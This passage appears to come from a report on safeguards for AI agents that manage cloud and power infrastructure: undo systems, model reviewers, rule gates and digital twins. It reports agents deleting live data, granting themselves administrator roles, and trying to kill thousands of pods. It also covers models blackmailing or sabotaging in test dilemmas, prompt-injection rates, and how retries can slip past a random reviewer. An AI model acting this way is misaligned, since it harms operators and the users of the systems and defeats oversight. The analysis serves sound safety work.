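Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions and the e-mail server's delayed rejection work on the same principle. Railway's delay didn't help in the PocketOS incident because the agent used an interface that lacked it. Similarly, when Podala Narasimha's policy refuses a deletion, it instructs the agent to propose an edit to a version-controlled configuration instead. A colleague can review the edit and later reverse it, though reversing it would recreate the service without any data lost in the deletion.

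An undo can fail partway through. Bindschaedler (2026), in *Rebooting Microreboot*, describes a repair system that records each completed step in a journal, so that after a crash it can finish the transaction or reverse it. If a reversal fails, the system alerts an operator and attempts no further reversal. Stratus's proof assumes that undo always succeeds, even from a total outage. This is a strong assumption, because the undo agent works through the cluster's own control software, which may also have crashed.

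### Results with and without undo

Chen and colleagues report that Stratus solved at least 1.5 times as many repair problems as earlier agents on two sets of simulated cloud failures, AIOpsLab and ITBench. They ran it with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3. They also switched off parts of the system to find out where the gain came from. These are the success rates with GPT-4o.

| Agent | AIOpsLab (13 problems) | ITBench (18 problems) |
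|---|---|---|
| Best earlier agent | 46.2% | 9.2% |
| Stratus, one attempt only | 15.4% | 11.1% |
| Stratus, retries without undo | 23.1% | 50.0% |
| Stratus, retries with undo | 69.2% | 50.0% |

The AIOpsLab column is the best evidence for undo. Stratus's first plan solved two of the 13 problems. Retrying from wherever the failed attempt had left the system raised the total to three, and retrying from the restored state raised it to nine. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to failed repairs piling up and making the system harder to save. The extra attempts made Stratus slower and more expensive than the best earlier agent. It averaged 812 seconds per problem, against 223, and cost about four times as much.

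Undo made no difference on ITBench. In eight of the 18 problems, restarting the failing program was enough to solve the problem, because the software that injected the fault didn't recognise the new copy and left it alone. Chen and colleagues concede that restarting may not work on faults that persist, such as a wrong configuration or a broken disk. The agent also corrected many of its own bad changes on the next attempt, including one that used a hallucinated image name.

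The evidence that undo helps agents succeed therefore comes from only six problems and a model from 2024. Better models may need undo less. On SREGym without noise, Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 repaired only slightly more faults than Claude Code, which had the same model but no undo agent. This is weak evidence, because the two systems differ in other ways. Undo may still make an agent safer even if the agent rarely needs it, but success rates don't measure that.

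### Harm before the reversal

Users experience a severity of 30 before the bad upgrade ends at 15, and the proof leaves out the time they spend at 30. Chen and colleagues describe the steps inside a transaction as hidden, but they mean hidden from the other agents, and customers can still see them.

As an example with invented durations, suppose the bad upgrade keeps the service at severity 24 for one minute and at 30 for two minutes before the undo agent finishes. Compared with leaving the service at 15, that adds 9 × 1 + 15 × 2 = 39 severity-minutes. Five such failures would add 195, equal to 13 more minutes of the original fault. Stratus retried five times or more in over 30% of the AIOpsLab problems, although most failed attempts may well have been milder than this one.

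Bindschaedler warns that a reversible action can cause harm before anyone reverses it, and the results suggest that such actions can do a good deal of damage. Bindschaedler's system offers agents seven actions, such as restarting a service, limiting its traffic or changing the number of copies, each of which it can repeat, reverse or offset with a further action. In simulated incidents, agents with unrestricted tools caused harm in 77% of cases. Agents limited to the seven actions still caused harm in 24%, and adding a model to review their plans cut this to 4%.

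The simulation assumed the worst about how failures spread. In live tests on a small cluster, unrestricted agents caused harm in 27 of 30 incidents, and restricted agents in none of 30. But "harm" meant that errors or delays rose by more than 10% for over 30 seconds, after a five-second grace period, so a 20-second outage would not count. Even a restart, the mildest of repairs, can affect many services. In records from Alibaba's cloud that Bindschaedler analysed, restarting one service affected a median of eight services and at most 177.

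Defenders of undo can fairly reply that human engineers also make incidents worse before they make them better, often without a checkpoint. Trying a change on a few servers first can also reduce the harm done before the change is reversed. Limiting an agent's reach may reduce harm as much as reversing its mistakes does. In *ANI-Gamut* (2026), agents changed a shared communication network through a system with built-in validation and rollback, and no run caused damage outside its own area. The paper attributes this to the isolation between the network's tenants.

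### Damage that does not raise the score

Stratus undoes a change only if the severity score rises, so it can keep a harmful change if the score doesn't reflect the damage. With all weights equal to 1, a system with nine alerts, four violated customer agreements and two unhealthy machines has a severity of 15. If a repair leaves three alerts, eight violated agreements and no unhealthy machines, severity falls to 11 and Stratus commits the change, even though the number of violated agreements has doubled. An agent could also lower the score by removing a program that raises alerts.

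Chen and colleagues know that a single measure can mislead. In one AIOpsLab problem, a service had started with the wrong program file. Every component looked healthy, but 115 of 117 test requests failed. Stratus detected the failure because it also sends its own requests and checks whether the alerts have cleared before it declares a repair finished. It then found the wrong file and replaced it.

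None of these checks would detect the loss of data that nobody is currently using. If an agent removes the only copy of last year's records, no alert goes off, no request fails, and the transaction commits. If Stratus had moved the records to a backup volume, someone could still recover them, but only if they discovered the loss before the backup expired. Chen and colleagues argue that undo protects against side effects too slight to set off an alert. This is true only of failed attempts, which Stratus reverses completely; it leaves the side effects of successful attempts in place.

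### Other people's changes and outside effects

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring a state exactly: someone recorded the earlier state in full, the agent can write it back without a person's help, and nobody outside has seen the changed state or acted on it.

Restoring an earlier state may be a mistake even when a program can do it. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent edited a file and another writer then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy erased the second writer's work. Merging the versions kept both changes, but the merge program had to stop when the edits overlapped. In a database test, an agent created a table and somebody else added a row to it. Dropping the table returned the database to its exact earlier state but destroyed the added row.

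Something similar could happen in a cluster if an engineer raises a service's memory limit while Stratus is repairing that service. If the repair fails, the undo agent restores the old configuration, including the old limit. Stratus lets only one of its own agents write at a time, but this rule doesn't cover engineers or other automation. Stratus restores only the objects it changed, which keeps such accidents fairly small. But it has no equivalent of Brown and Patterson's replay step, which was meant to preserve what users had done since the checkpoint.

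Effects on outside systems are harder still to undo. Some agent software can return an agent to an earlier point in its work, but this does not reverse the agent's actions on other systems and may cause the agent to repeat them. *ACRFence* (2026) gives the example of an agent that makes a bank payment and is then restored to a checkpoint from before the payment. The model generates a new reference number, so the bank accepts the payment again. An order for new cloud machines could go through twice in the same way.

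Few products offer a way to undo what an agent has done. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (2026) examined 38 software frameworks for running agents and found none that provides actions to reverse or compensate for what an agent has done to outside systems. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with long-term memory, found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works. Rubrik, a security company, sells a "rewind" for changes that agents make to files, databases and configurations. A Rubrik manager said in IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake* (2026) that bank transfers and actions outside a customer's own systems are harder to undo.

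### Floods, feeders and refused commands

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo is not practical for every change, especially where outside systems are involved. They propose refusing irreversible commands or converting them into reversible ones, as Stratus already does. Bindschaedler's system likewise blocks irreversible commands unless an operator authorises them separately.

This approach works well in a cloud service, where configurations are text and any copy of a program can replace another. But someone still has to decide which commands are irreversible, and people disagree about that. Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools that agents use, from R0 for tools that only read to R4 for effects such as disclosing information to outsiders. Of the 203 tools that do more than read, they rated 115 as R4. When one of them reviewed a sample with an AI's help, only 75 of 148 ratings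 matched the original ones, and most of the new ratings that differed were stricter.

In a physical system, a command can be reversible even when its effects are not. An agent that opens a breaker can usually close it again within seconds. But if the breaker is on the feeder (the supply line) to a hospital, the hospital loses power in the meantime, and closing the breaker doesn't undo whatever happened there. Closing a floodgate stops more water from reaching a street but leaves the street flooded. Sometimes reversing the command doesn't even restore the equipment. After the European grid split into three in 2006, closing the line that E.ON Netz had opened would not have reconnected the three parts.

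Engineers can make some physical commands reversible. They can connect a hospital to a second feeder before disconnecting the first, so it never loses power. An agent that controls cooling can change the temperature by half a degree and wait, leaving time to reverse the change before anything overheats. An agent that controls a floodgate can open it only as far as the channel below can take the water. But each of these requires knowing in advance how much load the second feeder can carry, how quickly the room warms, or how much water the channel can hold. So making a physical command reversible tends to require the rules and predictions that undo was supposed to make unnecessary.

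Delaying an action's effect, as Railway and the e-mail server do, works only when there is time to wait. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) points out that programmers can easily undo changes with git, a version-control system, but people responding to incidents usually have nothing comparable. Their changes take effect at once and are often irreversible, and the work may be too urgent to wait for a person's approval.

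Refusing a command also has consequences. When a grid is short of power, operators sometimes disconnect some customers to prevent a much larger blackout. Those customers can't get the lost hours back, so a strict rule against irreversible effects would forbid an agent from disconnecting them. The agent would have to pass the decision to a person while the lines still in service heat up.

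## The case for relying on the model's own judgment and on model reviewers

Nobody could list in advance every situation that justifies disconnecting some customers to save the rest of a grid. A human operator would consider what the action is for and what would happen without it. Some developers believe a capable model can do this too, so they focus on training the agent well and having a second model review its commands.

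Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026) argue in *AIR* that an action's safety often depends on intent and context, which a fixed boundary doesn't capture, and that agents keep producing new plans that can fail in new ways. Anthropic reports examples from its own use of Claude Code's auto mode, in which a model screens each command. In one session, an agent asked to set up read-only access to billing data chose a role with full control of the cloud account. In another, the agent tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods (groups of running containers) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of processors. The screening model stopped both.

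A written rule that capped the number of pods could have stopped the second action. The first, granting an administrator role, is harder to write a rule for because it is sometimes what the user wants. The mistake can be detected only by comparing the role with the request. A reviewer with access to the task might well have stopped the PocketOS deletion too, because deleting a live storage volume had nothing to do with fixing a staging environment.

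Anthropic also expects auto mode to become safer as its models' judgment improves. Written rules, by contrast, have to be improved by someone finding and filling each gap.

### Training on reasons

An agent's own judgment comes from its training and from the instructions in its prompt. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared ways of training that judgment. They put Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could reach its goal through blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime, and it misbehaved in 22% of cases.

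Training the model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting the same sort of temptation only cut the rate to 15%. Examples in which the assistant also explained its values cut it to about 3%. The most efficient material, in which a user describes an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, was quite unlike the test. Three million tokens (word fragments) of this advice worked as well as about 85 million tokens of examples resembling the test.

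The advice also improved the model's behaviour on a broader automated assessment. Training on the test scenario improved behaviour in other situations less. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained that way, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

Kutasov and colleagues blame much of the original problem on a gap in the Claude 4 models' training. Nearly all of their safety training consisted of conversations without tools, which was enough for a chatbot but not for an agent. Adding descriptions of tools to those conversations substantially reduced misbehaviour, even though the tools did not help with the user's request.

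Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), from the same company, was gloomier, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often carries over poorly to new situations and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues showed that carefully chosen training can carry over, mostly in experiments on older models, while Lindsey describes what often happens in practice. An operator cannot easily tell how well a particular model's training carried over, so good behaviour in the developer's tests is weak evidence of how the model will behave on a power network. In developers' tests, recent models still occasionally exceed the access they were given. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes several such incidents partly to motivated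 reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

Even after perfect training of this kind, factual errors would remain a large problem, because the training teaches a model what it should do, not what is true of the system it controls. An agent with excellent values will still shut down the wrong server if it misreads which one is idle.

Safety instructions in the prompt require fewer resources than training, take effect at once and influence behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues, for instance, produced their better examples by adding instructions to the prompt of the model that wrote them. But nothing outside the model enforces such instructions, as the PocketOS case shows.

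### How a reviewer reaches a verdict

A reviewer model can check a command before it runs. In Claude Code's auto mode, the reviewer reads the conversation and decides whether the proposed action matches what the user asked for. It blocks actions that go beyond the task, target infrastructure it doesn't recognise as trusted, or seem to follow hostile text the agent has read, according to documentation quoted in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (Willison, 2026). The agent can then try another approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system goes back to asking the user.

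Anthropic compared sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, on the level of a damaged production system, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. The comparison was not an experiment, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, and another model graded the harm.

A model reviewer can also write a program to do the checking. *GuardAgent* (Xiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) turns a safety request in ordinary language into a step-by-step plan, and then into code. In the paper's example, hospital policy bars administrative staff from laboratory data, and an administrator asks an agent for a patient's test results. GuardAgent's code compares the databases in the agent's query with those the user's role may open, finds that the laboratory database isn't permitted,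 and denies the request. Once written, the code gives the same answer every time it runs on the same inputs. But the model writes new code for each case, so nobody reviews the program before it runs.

GuardAgent's verdicts were right in over 98% of hospital cases and over 83% of cases involving web tasks such as renting a car without a licence. Chen, Kang and Li (2025), in *ShieldAgent*, object that GuardAgent relies on the model's internal knowledge instead of explicitly enforcing outside policies. Their reviewer extracts rules from policy documents and groups them by the actions they govern. When an agent proposes an action, the reviewer looks up only the relevant group and uses tools to check whether each condition in those rules holds.

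ShieldAgent does not treat every broken rule as a veto. Each rule has a weight, learned from real or simulated data, and the reviewer allows an action only if

$$P(\text{act}) - P(\text{refrain}) \ge \epsilon$$

Each probability is proportional to *e* raised to the total weight of the rules that would hold. Suppose that all the rules have the form "do this only if a condition is met". Refraining then breaks none of them. If acting breaks one rule of weight θ, the difference is

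$$\frac{1 - e^{\theta}}{1 + e^{\theta}}$$

This is about −0.46 for a weight of 1 and about −0.91 for a weight of 3. With the threshold ε at −0.5, the reviewer would permit the first violation and refuse the second. With ε at 0, it would refuse both.

Chen, Kang and Li weight the extracted rules because some may be wrong, and enforcing all of them absolutely would block too many safe actions. Weighting is sensible for a shopping website's policy but much less suitable for a power line's rating, which an operator would not want a model to trade off against anything. In tests on web agents under attack, ShieldAgent found 90.1% of the violated rules, with a false positive rate of 4.8%.

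These results show that a model can apply an existing policy, but they are weaker evidence that it can judge a plan no rule covers.

### What a reviewer added in RAIL Guard

In *RAIL Guard*, Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026) tested a reviewer on tasks closer to operations work. They wrote 400 scenarios in five areas: financial transactions, health data, email, files and databases, and system administration. Three annotators agreed on which were safe. Four models attempted every scenario under each of four arrangements, for 6,400 runs in all.

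In the first arrangement, the agent had no guard. In the second, a reviewer scored the agent's written answer and held back the tool call if the text failed. In the third, the reviewer examined the tool call itself before it ran, considering the tool's risk class, the parameters, the user's request and the agent's reasoning. It returned a risk score, an explanation and a verdict of allow, warn or block. The fourth also let the agent revise a blocked plan. The table shows the percentage of unsafe executions.

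| Arrangement | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.3 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 8.0 | 16.8 | 8.0 | 9.6 | 10.6 |
| Text review | 7.2 | 14.0 | 2.4 | 8.8 | 8.1 |
| Review before action | 5.2 | 13.2 | 6.8 | 5.6 | 7.7 |
| Review before action, with revision | 4.4 | 14.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 7.1 |

The improvements from review before action (p = 0.027) and from the full method (p = 0.007) were statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold, while the improvement from text review fell just short (p = 0.060). A direct comparison of text review and review before action found no significant difference (p = 0.744), so these results do not prove that checking the command works better than checking the text.

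The paper reports 1,600 runs for each arrangement, but every model's rate is a multiple of 0.4%, which fits 250 scenarios per model better than 400. The rates are therefore probably percentages of the dangerous scenarios only. If so, the agents avoided about nine in ten dangerous actions without any guard, which supports relying on their own judgment.

The reviewer's contribution was modest. Review before action removed 27% of the unsafe executions, and adding revision raised this to 33%. In Anthropic's study, auto mode's reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, but those were clearly dangerous, and many of RAIL Guard's commands may have been harder to recognise as such.

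The full method only reduced the unsafe rate from 21.5% to 16.5% in system administration, the area most like running infrastructure. It reduced the rate from 21.5% to 10.5% in file and database work, and eliminated unsafe access to health data. This may be because the danger of a system command often depends on the state of the machine, which the reviewer can't see in the command. Verma and colleagues recommend setting specific policies for system administration and involving a person when an agent uses high-risk tools.

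Review did not noticeably stop agents from finishing legitimate work. They completed 70.2% of tasks without a guard and between 70.8% and 71.3% with one. Both this passage and a chart caption in the same paper describe the completion rate as stable, but the caption gives it as 34% to 38%, so the actual rate is uncertain. Reviewing actions before the agent took them wrongly blocked about 2% of safe actions.

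### A newer model that was less safe

GPT-5.3 carried out unsafe actions about twice as often as its predecessor, GPT-5.2. Yet fewer of its written answers had failed when Verma and colleagues scored both models for qualities such as safety, fairness and reliability (9.4%, against 17.0% for GPT-5.2). They suggest that OpenAI designed GPT-5.3 for coding agents, which probably made it more likely to use tools in general, and so to carry out both dangerous and legitimate requests. Even with the full method, GPT-5.3's unsafe rate was 14.0%, well above that of GPT-5.2 with no guard.

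This weakens the case for expecting better models to solve the problem. An operator who upgrades the agent to get better diagnoses may also get one that acts more readily, and won't be able to detect the change from the model's record in conversation. The operator would need to repeat the safety tests, with the agent using tools, after every upgrade.

How much a reviewer helps also depends on the agent. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, hidden instructions succeeded against recent Claude models in an average of 0.09% of attempts with no reviewer, so there were almost no successful attacks for a reviewer to prevent. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, they succeeded in 19.03% of attempts, and OpenAI's review mode cut this to 5.83%.

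In RAIL Guard, text review worked unusually well for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Verma and colleagues attribute this to the model's strong refusals, since it tends not to call a tool when it refuses in words. That would explain a low rate without a guard, but it does little to explain why adding the guard lowered the rate from 8.0% to 2.4%.

### When both models make the same mistake

A reviewer is most useful when it notices what the agent missed. The chance that a bad command runs is

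$$P(\text{agent errs}) \times P(\text{reviewer misses it} \mid \text{agent errs})$$

Tests that use commands written by researchers can understate a reviewer's miss rate, because a working agent mostly sends the reviewer commands that looked right to a similar model. Suppose a reviewer misses 11% of dangerous commands in such a test. If an agent then proposes 100 dangerous commands, and 40 of them come from a misconception that both models share, the reviewer misses all 40 and about seven of the other 60, for an actual miss rate of about 47%.

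The security company Backslash Security raises this concern about auto mode, asking whether one AI model can guard another. The original reviewer was Claude Sonnet 4.6, from the same family as the agents it was checking. Backslash Security quotes Anthropic's figures, in which the reviewer missed 17% of real cases where an agent had gone beyond what the user intended. The 17% includes misses of every kind, so it doesn't show how many came from shared blind spots.

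Kutasov and colleagues tried to select good training examples with a preference model, which scores answers during training, and got worse results than with a simpler filter. They believe the preference model, like Claude itself, was poor at judging how an agent should behave in those dilemmas.

A model and its reviewer can also share biases, which are harder to notice than mistakes. Qureshi, summarising an interview with an alignment researcher, reports that Claude estimated a lower chance of the AI investment bubble bursting when the user mentioned possibly investing in Anthropic, but not when the user mentioned Google or OpenAI. A reviewer with the same bias would probably not flag the lower estimate.

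The problem is worst when an agent reviews itself. In AIR, a developer describes an incident in ordinary language, such as someone copying a sensitive file into an unprotected folder. After each relevant step, the agent checks whether this has happened, repairs the damage if it has, and writes a rule to prevent a repeat. Xiao and colleagues report detection rates above 90%. But if the agent copied the file because it wrongly believed the folder was protected, it will probably still believe so when it checks.

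### Asking twice

A language model normally chooses each word partly at random, so the same reviewer can allow a command on one run and block it on the next. Verma and colleagues did not measure how often this happens, but they did compare two kinds of reviewer. They scored the same written answers with a fast classifier and a slower language-model judge. The scores had a correlation of only 0.456, so one method's scores accounted for about a fifth of the variation in the other's. This suggests that many verdicts depend on which reviewer an operator uses.

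Because a reviewer's verdicts vary randomly, an agent that retries a blocked command may eventually get it through. If the reviewer blocks a dangerous command 89% of the time and each verdict is independent, the chance that at least one of three attempts gets through is 1 − 0.89³, or about 30%. Auto mode's limit of three blocks in a row is a reasonable precaution against repeated attempts.

Running the reviewer three times on each command and blocking the command if any run objects would cut the miss rate from 11% to about 0.1%, if the verdicts were independent. False refusals would rise from 0.4% to about 1.2% at the rate Anthropic reported for its first reviewer, or from 4.8% to nearly 14% at ShieldAgent's rate. The calculation holds only if misses are random. If the reviewer misunderstands what a command does, all three runs will probably produce the same wrong verdict.

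### Different reviewers, more evidence and a gate beneath

Using a reviewer model from another developer should remove some of the shared errors, but probably not all. The agents in SREGym ran on models from three developers but shared a bias towards the first plausible anomaly. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text.

People and model reviewers miss some of the same dangerous commands. In Anthropic's study, the model reviewer let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the human testers caught six of those. They would have caught about 16 if their errors had been unrelated to the model's. Requiring a person's approval as well as the model's would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

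Giving the reviewer separate evidence looks more promising. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, attacked auto mode with synthetic examples of harmful agent behaviour. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the reviewer more information about the environment, and the reviewer's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. For example, when a command could discard unsaved work, the reviewer now receives information about whether there is any. On a cluster, it could receive the direct server readings that would help a human reviewer.

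An agent's written reasoning is becoming less informative to reviewers. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so a reviewer that looks there for a bad motive or a false assumption will find less. Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) also point out in *guardscope* that a reviewer can't judge a command that never reaches it.

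An operator can back a model reviewer with fixed rules that it can't override. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) does this for agents that use files, networks and command lines. A program first checks each action against 170 written rules. If the result is ambiguous, a model gives its own verdict, and the stricter of the two applies. The model can therefore block a command that the rules would have allowed with a warning, but it can't approve one that they forbid. If the model is unavailable, the command goes to a person.

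This arrangement deals well with a reviewer that is too lenient. It is worse at finding dangers that nobody wrote a rule for, because AgentTrust does not consult the model when the rules clearly allow an action. An operator who wants the model to catch what the rules miss would have to send it the clearly allowed actions too, and accept the extra delay and false refusals.

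## Whether the check sees the true state of the system

Written rules, digital twins and model reviewers can only judge a command by the information they have. A gate protects a system if its data are correct, its model of the system is accurate and every command passes through it. TwinGridShield's proof assumes all three conditions. People who prefer a human operator or a reversible trial doubt that these conditions hold for long on a real system, and there is now some evidence on how badly gates perform when they don't.

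### Wrong numbers in the twin

In the three-bus network, the twin allowed the agent to open the direct line at a load of 60 MW because the remaining path had a rating of 70 MW. Suppose one line on that path can carry only 56 MW because someone installed a smaller part and never updated the record. The twin still compares 60 with 70 and approves the command, which puts the line 4 MW over its limit. The gate has calculated the flow correctly, and its log shows an ordinary approval.

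Rafy tested TwinGridShield under this kind of mismatch. The gate kept its original figures, while the simulated grid had different loads or lower ratings. The table shows the share of unsafe commands that the gate approved.

| Size of the error | Each load wrong by up to this much, in either direction | Every rating lower than recorded by this much |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 1.94% | 10.24% |
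| 10% | 4.02% | 16.85% |
| 20% | 5.63% | 30.09% |

Rating errors are more harmful because they are all in the same direction, while load errors in opposite directions at different buses partly cancel out. The difference appears in the three-bus network even with a single load. If the load in the twin is 60 MW, the true load must be at least 16.7% higher to overload a 70 MW path. If every load error between −20% and +20% is equally likely, an overload happens about one time in twelve. If the true rating is 20% below the recorded one, the approval is wrong every time.

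A grid would rarely have every rating 20% too high, so the last column is probably close to a worst case. But individual mistakes do occur and can last. White & Case's *American Electric Power Service Corporation (AEP), FERC Docket No. NP18-6* describes how a large American utility left two connecting sections out of its ratings database, so three transformers were rated too high for two years. Two of them ran above their true emergency ratings 3.6% and 2.2% of the time, and the company noticed the error only during a construction project. NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, warns that incorrect ratings can lead to widespread outages and fires (NERC, 2022).

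An operator could have the twin count only 80% of each recorded rating. The gate would then refuse the command when a line recorded at 70 MW can carry only 56 MW, but it would also refuse the same command when the 70 MW rating is correct.

### Readings that are missing or out of date

The twin also needs data on the grid's current state. Sensors cover only some points, so grid operators use a program called a state estimator to work out the rest. On August 14, 2003, the day of a major blackout in the United States and Canada, the estimator at MISO, which coordinated much of the Midwestern grid, could not assess conditions for most of the three hours from 12:37. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Causes of the August 14th Blackout* attributes this to human error and the loss of a line that had touched a tree.

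MISO's operators noticed at 12:15 that the estimator's result was wrong, according to the Public Service Commission of Wisconsin. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found that the analyst who corrected the fault forgot to switch the estimator's automatic runs back on, and that nobody discovered this until about 14:40. Until then, a gate that depended on the estimator could have checked commands against old data. To prevent this, a gate has to check the age of its data and refuse commands when the data are too old, but that would also have stopped an agent from relieving an overloaded line.

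Data can also go out of date between the check and the command. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes a large outage in October 2025 that happened this way, though it involved no AI agent. Several copies of a program update the internet addresses at which customers reach the database service DynamoDB. Before applying a plan for these addresses, each copy checks once that the plan is newer than the one in force. One copy was unusually slow, and by the time it reached DynamoDB's main address, another had already installed a newer plan. Relying on its earlier check, the slow copy overwrote the newer plan with its older one. A clean-up process then deleted the older plan, which left the service with no addresses. Customers could not connect for almost three hours, engineers had to repair the records by hand, and the after-effects lasted into the next afternoon.

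A check can give the right answer when it runs, but the system can change before the command is carried out. *Provenance-Isolated Epistemic Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) addresses this by repeating the check inside the same database transaction as the change, so that nothing can alter the condition in between. In one test, an agent proposed a repair for a burst of disk activity that ended before the repair could run. The pointless repair went ahead when the agent could choose whether to repeat the check, but the gate blocked it when the gate always repeated the check.

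A power grid has no such transactions, because a tree can touch a line at any moment. A grid gate can only keep the interval short. TwinGridShield's calculation takes less than a millisecond, but the readings it uses may be much older than that.

### When the agent and the gate share false evidence

Data errors are more dangerous when the agent and the gate use the same data. Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, studied this problem on a distribution grid, the local network that delivers power to homes and businesses. Solar panels raise the voltage there, so the operator sometimes limits their output. In the study, an agent asks to relax these limits, and a request is safe if the voltage stays within 5% of its nominal value everywhere on the grid.

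The agent and an ordinary twin gate use the same data about the network: readings from a few utility sensors, load forecasts, the utility's records, and figures that the solar systems report through their manufacturers' cloud services. If the reported figures make the voltage look lower than it is, the agent concludes that there is room for more solar power. The twin calculates from the same figures and gets the same result, so its approval adds no evidence that the figures are true. Utilities test for bad data by looking for measurements that contradict each other, but a distribution grid has few spare sensors that could contradict a false reading.

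Xia's remedy uses customers' electricity meters, which also measure voltage and whose readings reach the utility by a separate route. The gate picks four points where the request should raise the voltage most, and at each point *j* it requires that

$$y_j + \Delta \hat v_j \le V_{\max}$$

Here *y* is the meter reading, the second term is the rise the twin predicts, and the limit is 1.05 on a scale where 1 is the nominal voltage. Suppose the shared estimate at one house is 1.025, the true voltage is 1.035, and the request would add 0.020. The ordinary gate calculates 1.045 and approves the request, while the independent gate, with an accurate meter, calculates 1.055 and refuses it.

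The meters don't help if the twin predicts the wrong rise, so Xia adds a trial step. The gate first applies a quarter or half of the request and compares the metered change with the prediction. If they differ too much, it refuses the rest and passes the case to a person.

Xia tested several gates on 1,654 requests. A simulation with 123 buses and 26 solar systems represented the real network, and the operator's twin was a separate model built from records. The requests were deliberately hard, since each would bring the highest voltage just above or just below the limit. The first three columns of figures show the percentage of unsafe requests that each gate approved under three kinds of error. The last column shows the percentage of safe requests that each gate refused when all the data were correct.

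| Gate | False solar telemetry | Solar unit recorded on the wrong phase | Line impedance recorded wrongly | Safe requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twin with a bad-data test | 95 | 42 | 24 | 3 |
| Twin with a 1% safety margin | 22 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Second reading from the solar systems | 82 | 29 | 14 | 18 |
| Meters compared with the estimate | 58 | 40 | 24 | 4 |
| Meters used to recalculate the voltage | 3.2 | 28 | 12 | 21 |
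| The same, with a trial step | 3.1 | 12 | 10 | 22 |

A separate data source protected against false telemetry far better than a stricter limit did. Tightening the limit by a 1% margin still let through 22% of the unsafe requests and refused every safe one. Asking the solar systems for a second reading helped little because the answer came through the same compromised channel. The safe requests that the independent gate refused were all within 1% of the voltage limit, and Xia reports that it almost never refuses requests further from the limit.

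In Xia's comparison, the gate caught more unsafe requests when it used the independent readings directly than when it fed them into the state estimator with the other readings, as engineers normally would. With both gates set to refuse about the same share of safe requests, the direct check approved 8% of the unsafe requests and the estimator approach approved 32%. The estimator blended the four true readings with the false ones, which corrected only about a sixth of the error.

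An attacker who knew how the new gate worked did better. Xia's first version still took one input to the predicted rise from the solar telemetry, and attacks on that input got 87% of the unsafe requests approved. When Xia had the twin start from the operator's own settings, the figure fell to 20%, compared with 78% for the estimator with the same four readings. The 3.1% comes from an attack designed for the ordinary gate, so 20% is the fairer estimate for an informed attacker, though neither figure covers every possible attack.

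### Mistakes in the records

Errors can also be accidental. Distribution lines carry power on three phases, and utilities often don't know for certain which phase a customer is on. If the records place a solar unit on the wrong phase, the twin predicts a voltage rise on the wrong wires. The separate meters do little to catch this error because the gate uses the same records to decide which phase each meter is on. In this case, recalculating from the meter readings reduced unsafe approvals only from 42% to 28%, and the trial step brought them down to 12%.

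The trial step worked here because it tests the real network's response. The argument for reversible actions rests on the same idea, that a system's behaviour is better evidence than a model of it. The trial did not help against false telemetry, because the twin's prediction of the change was about right and only the starting point was wrong. Many of the remaining misses came after the smaller trial, which changed the voltage too little for the meters to show a clear discrepancy. A larger trial would reveal more but could push the voltage over the limit.

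The ordinary bad-data test caught gross errors, such as a switch recorded in the wrong position. But the gate then also blocked every safe request, and would have kept doing so until someone corrected the records.

The study simulates a single network, one moment at a time. Reading a meter on demand takes minutes in practice, which is fast enough to relax a limit on solar output but much too slow to relieve a line that is about to fail.

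### Agents that check for themselves

Xia also had language models make the decisions, and the results give some support to trusting a model's own judgment. Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 had tools to read meters, run the twin and apply a trial step. Xia had predicted that without a gate they would fail in the same way as the ordinary twin, but they didn't. They read the meters in 89% to 100% of episodes, and none of their decisions on 174 unsafe requests with false telemetry caused a violation. A script that trusted the estimate caused one every time.

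The models were less reliable when Xia added a note to the data saying that verification was not required. Haiku approved two unsafe requests without reading a meter, and Sonnet approved one after reading twelve meters, none of them where the voltage would rise most. Wrong phase records led to five violations in 69 unsafe requests across the three models. Adding instructions to the prompt to follow the checking procedure did not clearly help, as there were seven violations in the same 69 requests. When Xia applied the independent gate to the decisions the models had made without those instructions, it removed seven violations and added none.

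In a further experiment, Xia offered Haiku and Sonnet the gate as an optional tool. Haiku used it in 93% of episodes and Sonnet in all of them. Making it compulsory did not reduce violations, which went from 10 to 12 for Haiku and from 11 to 14 for Sonnet, out of 164 unsafe requests each. These differences could be due to chance. Nearly all the violations came from requests the gate had approved, mostly because the phase records were wrong. Better evidence would therefore have helped these models more than stricter enforcement.

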